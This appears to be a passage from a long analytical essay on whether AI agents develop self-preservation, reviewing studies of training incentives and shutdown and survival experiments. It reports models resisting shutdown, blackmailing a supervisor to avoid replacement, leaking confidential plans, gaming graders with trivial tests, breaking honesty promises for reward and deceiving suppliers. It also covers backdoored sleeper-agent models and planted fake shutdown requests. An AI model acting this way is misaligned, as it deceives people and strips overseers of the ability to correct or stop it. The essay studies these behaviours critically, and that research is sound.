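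We can treat this choice like the pump's offers. Suppose the agent's own goal gives it 1 for each step on which it acts as it prefers. If it does so during training, it gets 1 once, and the trainers then permanently change its goal. If it behaves as the trainers want for the remaining 100 steps of training, it gets nothing during those steps and 1 per step forever after. Waiting is therefore worth γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ), compared with 1 for acting now. The agent acts on its own goal immediately if γ = 0.9, because waiting is worth only 0.0003, but it waits if γ = 0.99, because waiting is then worth 36.6.

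This agent protects its goal, which for software may matter more than whether one particular copy keeps running. During training it would look exactly like an agent that cares only about immediate reward, since it accepts every reward on offer, but it would be accepting them because it values its future.

The argument applies only to an agent that already has a long-range goal, knows how training would affect it and can tell when training is over. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a certain date and badly afterwards. In the largest models, the behaviour often survived safety training. But the researchers had planted it, so the experiment is evidence about persistence and only weak evidence of how often such a goal would arise by itself. An agent that takes the rewarded action because it shares the designers'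 aim gets the same score as the far-sighted agent, so g between them is 0 and training favours neither.

Agents can learn to act for later reward without planning, if they are selected for their performance over a longer period than the one they are trained to consider. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Their agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their future selves, in which one action gave more reward now and the other gave less now but increased the reward available at the next step. With a discount factor of 0, an agent should always take the larger immediate reward. But agents often learned to give it up when training included an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst performers in a population with copies of the best. Agents that happened to favour the next step collected more reward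 between rounds of copying, so they were copied. Moving agents between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices, counteracted the effect.

A pump manufacturer could create the same incentive by accident if it trained twenty versions of a controller on single steps, ran each for a month and kept the one that moved the most water. The month-long trial would favor versions that take care of the motor, even though the training never rewarded this. Developers also compare and select large models over periods much longer than an episode, but a toy dilemma can't show how strong the resulting pressure is.

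### What reinforcement learning selects for

If the direct reward ends with the episode, we might expect training to produce agents that seek a high score in the current episode. An agent is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because it expects the grader, the process that scores its work, to reward them. An agent that pumps water because it wants the water moved isn't reward-seeking, even if it earns a high reward.

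In theory, reward-seeking can spread during training because it helps on many kinds of task. Suppose a model trains on one batch from each of a hundred kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets reinforced once, while working out what the grader rewards gets reinforced a hundred times, so it can become common even if it started out much rarer than the tricks. A toy model in *Physics of RL* behaves like this. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate by the end, however unlikely it is at the start. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability takes about the same multiple of extra variety to offset.

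Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework, which they tested on several training set-ups and models, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Self-preservation could be another such strategy, but only where lasting longer improves the score in many of the training tasks.

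Measuring reward-seeking is difficult because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believe. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The documents describe only what each party likes, never how AI systems behave, so the models have no conduct to imitate. The measure is then

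(rate of the style when the grader likes it and users don't) − (rate of the style when users like it and the grader doesn't)

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues had first tried describing one party's wishes at a time, but models inferred the other parties' wishes from the description. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Setting two parties' wishes against each other removes this ambiguity. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party for all three.

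They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

Another test involved higher stakes than coding style. The model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of runs in which it did so.

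| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late version. Højmark and colleagues also found that training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

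This is good evidence that the behavior of late versions of o3 on these tasks depended heavily on what they believed would score well. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned many ways to cheat on tasks and a slight drive to use them, but showed almost no other misconduct. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on particular kinds of task, and expect it to be strongest in areas such as coding, where companies train heavily.

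### Would a reward-seeker protect itself?

None of these experiments offered a model its survival. What a reward-seeker would do about its survival depends on which reward it seeks and over what period. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that "reward-seeking" can cover several motives. An AI might want a high score on the current episode, reinforcement for each action, or deployment regardless of its reward. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which want the grader's approval for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which want it in order to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification.

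These motives have different implications for shutdown:

| What the agent wants | If someone stops it mid-task | If someone retires it after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement for its present action | No reason to resist, unless resisting scores well immediately | No reason to resist |
| A high score on this episode | Reason to resist if stopping lowers the score | No reason to resist |
| To be deployed | Little reason to resist, if people will go on using the model | Reason to resist |
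| A long-term goal, with reward as a means | Depends on whether resisting would put the goal at risk | Reason to resist, unless a successor shares the goal |

The agent in the second row is like the pump with a fixed end date, and would resist shutdown less as the end approached. If its designers control the grader, they can also easily remove its resistance by giving full marks for stopping when asked. This would make an agent of the fourth kind stop too, but only while it expected the marks to affect something it cared about.

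Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish the second kind from the fourth, since both follow the grader when one is present. The late version of o3 that broke its promise may have been pursuing only a good score. Giving up an honest record for an immediate score is consistent with hidden long-term plans, but also with being an agent that would give up its own future for such a score.

Episode-limited motives might not last. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a running copy could acquire an ambitious long-term goal by chance, because someone gave it an ambitious task, or because it saw that seeking reward made no sense where nobody was grading it. It could then pass the goal on to other copies through shared memory or continued training, so the goal might need to arise only once. If each of 10,000 copies had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of acquiring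 it, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. Self-preservation could appear this way after training, but nobody has measured the actual chance per copy, so we don't know how likely it is.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Designers can try to prevent long-range aims by making training short-sighted, as in MONA, which replaces later rewards with an overseer's judgement. Besides testing MONA on the block-pushing game with a camera, Farquhar and colleagues used it to train a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The graders checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code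 did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better code.

In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then used the tone of the description to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its decisions became much worse. The MONA model's decisions didn't change, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

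In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think this happened because the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training. That fits the formula for how behaviours spread, since even a well-rewarded behaviour can't spread much if the model almost never tries it.

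Training with MONA reduced measured reward in both tasks, and the lost reward had come from cheating. Losing reward matters more where the measure is accurate. A pump's controller might learn that running the motor hot for an hour each week makes the pump last longer, but an overseer who thinks heat is always harmful would train it not to do this.

An agent trained with MONA can still benefit from misbehaviour that fits within one step, such as writing code that simply lists the expected answers, or from persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. The training also does not necessarily remove long-range goals that a model already has. A far-sighted agent of the kind Ngo and colleagues describe could take each action the overseer liked and come out of training with its goal largely intact.

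## Language-model agents in simulations where a task threatens survival

Training could give a language model a strong drive to survive, a weak one or none, so researchers have to test individual models. Several groups have put models in charge of a resource that can run out, such as a character's energy, a firm's cash or a stock of fish. When the resource does run out, the cause isn't always obvious.

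Suppose a taxi driver runs out of fuel. She may not care whether she can drive tomorrow. She may care, but less than she cares about the fare that used up her last litre. Or she may care a great deal and have misread the gauge. The stranded car looks the same in each case, but we could tell them apart by changing her circumstances:

| Why she ran out | If tomorrow's earnings were much higher | If someone fixed the gauge |
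|---|---|---|
| She doesn't value being able to drive tomorrow | Still runs out | Still runs out |
| She values tonight's fare more | Refuels | Still runs out |
| She lacks the competence to avoid it | Still runs out | Refuels |

Most of the experiments below vary neither the value of the agent's future nor the information the agent has, so their results often have more than one possible explanation.

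### A grid world with food and poison

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. It replaces the simple agents with eight language models. At each step, a model reads a short description of its character's surroundings and chooses what the character does on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. Food gives 50 units, and a character dies if its energy falls below zero. Characters can also give each other energy, kill each other to take it, or use 150 units to produce offspring.

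The prompt explains these rules but doesn't set a goal or tell the model to survive. It isn't entirely neutral, though, because it tells the model how many steps it has survived and asks for its "thoughts and feelings" before it acts.

The way the prompt presented the grid affected how long a character could last. All the models collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the coordinates of nearby objects as when it showed a map made of text characters. The food was worth the same either way, so this is a difference in competence.

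When food was plentiful, characters run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, although the prompt listed reproduction as an available action. Masumori and Ikegami nonetheless take this as a sign of an intrinsic drive. Most of these characters reproduced when they had barely more than the 150 units that reproduction uses up, which left them almost no reserve. That was fairly safe with so much food around, but a character that put its own survival first would have waited.

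### Treasure behind poison

In two further tests, the task directly threatened survival. In the treasure test, the model had to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and had poison on it in the other, with a warning in the prompt that a character that stepped on the poison "will die soon".

In the scarcity test, two characters started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test both with the usual prompt and with the added sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

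They report percentages without giving the number of runs, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, and the reported standard deviations also fit six runs. On that basis, these are the numbers of runs out of six:

| Model | Attacked, usual prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
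| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

When the treasure lay behind poison, compliance across all eight models fell from 45 of 48 runs to 31 of 48. The poison deterred some models, but the agents still went ahead in most runs. The drop from 100% to 33% stressed in the paper's abstract occurred in three models. GPT-4o-mini also complied in 33% of runs with poison, but in only 50% on the safe path. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

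Masumori and Ikegami don't report whether any compliant character died, or whether it reached the treasure first. They give each model a "progress" score, which is probably the number of steps north, but they don't define it. Most models scored 14.0 on the safe path, while the three models that always complied scored only 6.7 when there was poison. The treasure may have been closer in that version, or the characters may have died on the way.

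GPT-4o's progress with poison averaged 1.3 over six runs, for a total of about 8. Unless some of its characters went backwards, its two compliant runs averaged at most about 4, well short of 6.7. So "compliance" may mean only that a character entered the poison.

It is unclear whether "soon" meant that the character would die before or after reaching the treasure. This matters because the model's only task ended after 20 steps and, like LeCun's coffee robot, its character had nothing left to do afterwards. A model that cared only about the treasure should have entered the poison if it expected to reach the treasure before dying. If it expected to die first, entering would have achieved nothing, so it could have refused without valuing survival.

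A better test would state exactly how many steps the poison takes to kill and vary what a surviving character could gain later. Suppose a second treasure appeared at step 40. A model that values survival as a means should become less willing to enter the poison as the second treasure becomes more valuable. A model that refuses no matter how little it could gain by surviving is more likely to have a fixed aversion to dying.

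Masumori and Ikegami also counted hesitation, meaning any move near the edge of the poison that wasn't northward. GPT-4o averaged 11.0 such moves per run and GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2, which fits the idea that GPT-4o was reluctant to die. But GPT-4o-mini averaged 9.3 on the safe path, where nothing threatened it, so much of its failure in both versions of the task probably came from poor navigation.

### Instinct or imitation?

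Masumori and Ikegami describe their results as the first empirical evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in language-model agents. In the scarcity test, their most dramatic example, GPT-4o killed the other character in five of six runs, and one character told its victim before attacking, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." With 20 units of energy, a character that stands still lasts about 20 steps, and killing the other one can add at most 20 more. As there was no food, this could only delay death, but the models could see only nearby squares and may have acted on the possibility of food further away.

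GPT-4o protected itself in both tests, as we might expect if one instinct explained both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, killed the other character in half its runs but entered the poison every time, while GPT-4.1-mini never attacked but usually avoided the poison. One could say that Gemini 2.5 Pro gives its character's survival priority over the other character's but not over its task, and that GPT-4.1-mini does the reverse. But if each model needs its own ranking, "survival instinct" doesn't predict much about what a model will do. The paper also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

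Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that models absorb reasoning about survival in training because people's writing is full of it. A model that continues a story about a starving character may make the character fight or share its food because characters in such stories do. This would explain why models act as if they had goals when the prompt gives them none.

If a model is imitating stories, its behaviour should depend on how the prompt describes the scene, not just on how much surviving would help. When the prompt called the scene a game but kept the same rules, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, according to the paper's table, though the paper's text has this result the wrong way round. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before.

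I think this favours imitation for GPT-4o, but only weakly, because a model that valued survival might also care less about dying in a game. The sample is also tiny. If the extra sentence had no effect, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would still appear about 8% of the time, and Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models. Milder wording than "attack and kill" gave similar results, so the attacks don't seem to depend on that phrase.

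A much newer model can be just as sensitive to a single sentence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in an environment built to tempt it. Adding a line that called the environment part of a benchmark cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and concern cheating, not survival, but they suggest that one prompt can't reveal a model's general attitude, and that results from one version may not apply to the next.

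Even if the behaviour is imitation, a model that acts out a survival story while controlling real equipment could do real damage. But a character's death is not the model's own, because the model keeps running afterwards, just as the curiosity-driven agents kept running after they died in their games.

### Keeping a business open

In a longer test, the agent runs a business that must keep earning money to stay open. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The model emailed suppliers, set prices and directed a second program that stocked the machine and collected cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the final value of the model's cash and stock.

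Survival rarely conflicts with the task of running the vending business. The business can earn money only while it is open, and unlike de Finetti's company, it pays no dividends. A model that tries to make money therefore has a reason to avoid bankruptcy, and if it goes bankrupt anyway, the most likely cause is a lack of competence.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the single human who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went wrong, usually in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the model assumed that the goods had arrived. When the second program couldn't find them, the model went off on a tangent instead of waiting a few hours:

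- In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that ten days without sales meant failure, and declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money left.
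- In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them in the correct format. It didn't recover in the remaining 1,300 or so messages.

These failures came from misreading the situation. A more cautious model might not have done better, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed a solvent business because it gave too much weight to the risk of failure.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. Removing it took away the threat of bankruptcy but didn't increase sales, because the model tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. With a fee of $5, every run ended before day 100, even though an agent that did nothing could have paid the fee for 100 days from its starting money.

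Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the failures either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its working memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory.

### Newer models and larger profits

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to the prompt, the model will be judged only on its bank balance at the end of the year. A model that does nothing now runs out of money, because the year's fees come to $730 and it still starts with $500.

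In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs. Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, whereas the earlier Grok 4.3 had finished with $35. By mid-November the highest score was $16,484, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. These scores are far below the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, a figure cited on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

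Some of the newer models also deceive their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once tried to get cheaper stock by telling a new supplier that its previous supplier's prices were about 21% lower than the ones it had paid. A model can behave ruthlessly in pursuit of profit, so ruthlessness in a simulation where agents can also die isn't enough to show that they value survival.

Caution can be just as misleading. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the November ranking, with $9,628. 新智元 reports that it recognised the test and remembered details from the original paper. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result. Fable 5.2's comments suggest that it was at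 least partly reacting to being tested, though from its orders alone we might have concluded that it was protecting its business from bankruptcy, like the people who hoarded cash in Oprea's experiment.

In *AutoVend* (2026), the model manages a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple set of inventory rules. The rules don't value anything, so an agent can apparently keep a business supplied without valuing survival.

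Real businesses have proved harder still. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money in the 77 hours they ran, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
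| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery times too literally. Its businesses kept most of their money, but it may not have been trying to keep them going, since spending little was also the best way to limit losses over 77 hours. No business came close to bankruptcy, and even the one with the largest loss, $503, kept almost half its starting money. A much longer trial might reverse the ranking, because a business that never sells anything will eventually run out of money, while one that advertises may find regular customers.

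### Sharing a resource that can collapse

A group can also destroy a resource it depends on even when every member would prefer to keep it. *GovSim*, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tests this with a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains, five copies of the same model share a resource, and each privately decides every month how much to take. If less than 5 units remain, the resource collapses and no one can take any more.

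Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, they can fish indefinitely. If one takes 15 and the others still take 10, the stock falls to 90 tonnes, then 70, then 30, and in the fourth month they empty the lake. The greedy agent gains 5 extra tonnes in each of the first three months but loses the 10 tonnes a month it could have kept catching.

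In the 2024 experiments, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. These models are now very old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

It also doesn't show why the agents failed. An agent may not care about later months, may value a large catch now more, or may not understand how fast the stock recovers. Unlike a lone pump or taxi driver, it may also expect others to overfish, in which case leaving fish in the lake only gives them more to take.

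One version of the fishing simulation tests whether agents overfish because they don't understand the consequences. Before each harvest, the agents read in their prompt that there will be fewer fish next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. If an agent then takes less, it probably hadn't worked this out for itself. If it keeps overfishing, ignorance of the limit is a much less likely explanation, but we still don't know whether it puts too little value on the future or doesn't trust the others. Pairing it with partners that always take a sustainable amount would help to separate these explanations, because an agent that held back only with reliable partners would have shown that it valued later harvests.

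## Language-model agents told to stop or about to be replaced

Some researchers threaten the model itself, instead of a simulated character, by telling it that someone is about to stop or replace it. Most of these tests interrupt the model during a task, which makes resistance hard to interpret. The model may be protecting its own operation or only trying to finish the task.

To tell these apart, we can ask when an agent would have a reason to resist:

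| Situation | It only wants to finish the task | It has a longer-term goal | It values running for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stops it halfway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone stops it after it has finished | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone cancels the task and stops it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A successor with the same goals takes over | No | No | Yes |

An agent with a reason to resist might still stop because it gives more weight to obeying instructions. So compliance shows only that any such reason wasn't strong enough.

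### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiment stops the agent halfway through its task, when all three kinds of agent have a reason to resist. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research first reported it in 2025, and Thorstad describes the version they published in 2026. Thirteen models solved a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

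Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt them. Some models still resisted when the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, which is more surprising. This instruction reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% with an added instruction to shut down even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

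In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argue that unclear instructions explain much of this behaviour. They built a similar test in which a shutdown would prevent the model from submitting its answers, and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
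|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the prompt explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Schlatter and colleagues' figures, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early. o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

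Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was often unsure what the researchers wanted. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the original version, its reasoning questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share rose to 89% of failures when the prompt had told it in advance to allow shutdown.

The last version in the table is the most informative about self-preservation. Like LeCun's coffee robot, the model lets someone turn it off once it has finished its work. An agent that valued running for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. If the model cared much about its future, the threat to wipe and replace it should also have made resistance more likely, but it didn't. These results don't rule out a weak preference for survival, or one that shows up rarely. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as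 high as about 0.3%.

A reader objected in the comments that the models may have recognised that avoiding shutdown was useful, but cared more about following explicit instructions. If so, the experiment does show instrumental reasoning, and clearer instructions only override it. One author replied by distinguishing a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, where a model avoids shutdown to finish its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself, learned in training. The author thought the narrow kind and instruction-following were enough to explain the results.

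Self-preservation that serves only a model's present task still seems to be instrumental reasoning, since Omohundro's chess robot protects itself for the same sort of reason. But distinguishing it from a general tendency toward self-preservation matters for predicting what a model would do. A model that protects only its present task should be easy to stop between tasks, while one with the general tendency might resist then too.

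### Replacement with and without a conflict of goals

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Aengus Lynch and colleagues threatened the model more directly. In one experiment, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to Lawfare, the model that blackmailed most often did so in 96% of cases.

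A model facing replacement might be protecting its goal rather than itself, so Lynch and colleagues also tested replacement by a model with the same goals. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that models still sometimes chose blackmail in that test. This choice is hard to explain if a model cares only about its goal.

The experiments also covered the opposite case, where the model's goal conflicted with the company's but nobody threatened the model. In Lawfare's account, an AI with a mission such as promoting American industry worked for a company that later changed direction, and an apparent competitor asked it for confidential plans. Some models leaked information in these scenarios, so models can misbehave without being threatened.

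*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* concludes that models turn to coercion when they themselves are threatened, whether or not their goals are threatened too. But it cites a 2025 study by Gomez in which two models produced coercive messages with neither a conflict of goals nor an imminent threat. That result counts equally against explanations based on threats and explanations based on goals.

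Another possibility is that the models were continuing a story. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chat and left gaps when the model worked as an agent with tools. They think that in those gaps, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it had learned to expect an AI character to act. They tested this by training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

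In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. This fits with the model playing a character, but nobody has shown that changing the name affects how it responds to a threat of shutdown.

Low rates in newer models are hard to interpret because developers can train on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved more often than later Claude models in situations unlike those it had trained on. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario with several models, which refused under ordinary step-by-step prompting. However, the paper reports only a few runs and calls for harder, less public scenarios.

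In April, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that this might reflect a general aversion to harming other agents, perhaps learned from human writing. If so, a model could resist a shutdown order without placing any special value on its own operation.

### Shutdown requests in ordinary coding work

A single dramatic scenario can't show how often models resist shutdown in everyday use. In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues developed a way to turn any recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test. They cut the recording off at some point, insert a request to stop, and ask a model to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request is genuine. The researchers block any further work it attempts.

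They tested seven models with six different requests at ten points in each recording. There were 50 recordings from each of three sources, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in:

- 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs to fix in real software
- 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line
- 1.4% of tests on SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions with real developers

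A few models account for most of these failures. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 11.7% of its Terminal-Bench tests, while Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed in at most 0.3% of tests in each of the three settings.

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller version in which a model couldn't tell whether a request was genuine. The seven models failed to stop much more often, on average about 6.6% of the time on SWE-bench and 17.3% on Terminal-Bench. The researchers also planted fake requests, which the models should ignore, in files and database results that the models read while working.

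| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no check available | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

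Fable 5's results illustrate why failing to stop isn't necessarily self-preservation. It ignored many genuine requests when it had no way to check them, but it also ignored nearly all the fake ones, and it always stopped when a check was available. Distrust of the message explains this pattern better than self-preservation does. But the version with the check also told models explicitly how to stop, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to verification.

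Distrust can't explain every failure, because 61% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request but postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix.

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to classify the reasons that models gave for not stopping. The main categories, as shares of the failures in each setting, were:

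| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but uses the command to postpone | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Some of these failures look like mistakes, especially when a model agreed to stop but used the wrong command. Models often gave reasons related to the task, but the classification doesn't show how often they mentioned their own survival. None of its eight questions was about survival, so a failure where the model gave only this reason would have been counted under "other", which makes up 8% to 17% of failures. A model's stated reason may also differ from the real cause.

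If models are protecting unfinished work, we might expect them to resist more as they get closer to completing it, because a programmer's work, unlike the pump's, may be worth little until it is finished and submitted. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, however, they peaked around the middle and then fell, partly because Qwen objected less often that requests were suspicious. SWE-chat showed no clear trend.

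These tests have a practical advantage over fictional blackmail scenarios because models may find them harder to recognise as tests. Two other models estimated the probability that each conversation was a test. Their estimates averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat tests, about the same as the 0.81 for conversations from real use. However, the method can't detect a model that prevents anyone from asking it to stop, and it tests only goals given to models in the conversation, not goals they acquired in training.

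### Cancelling the task

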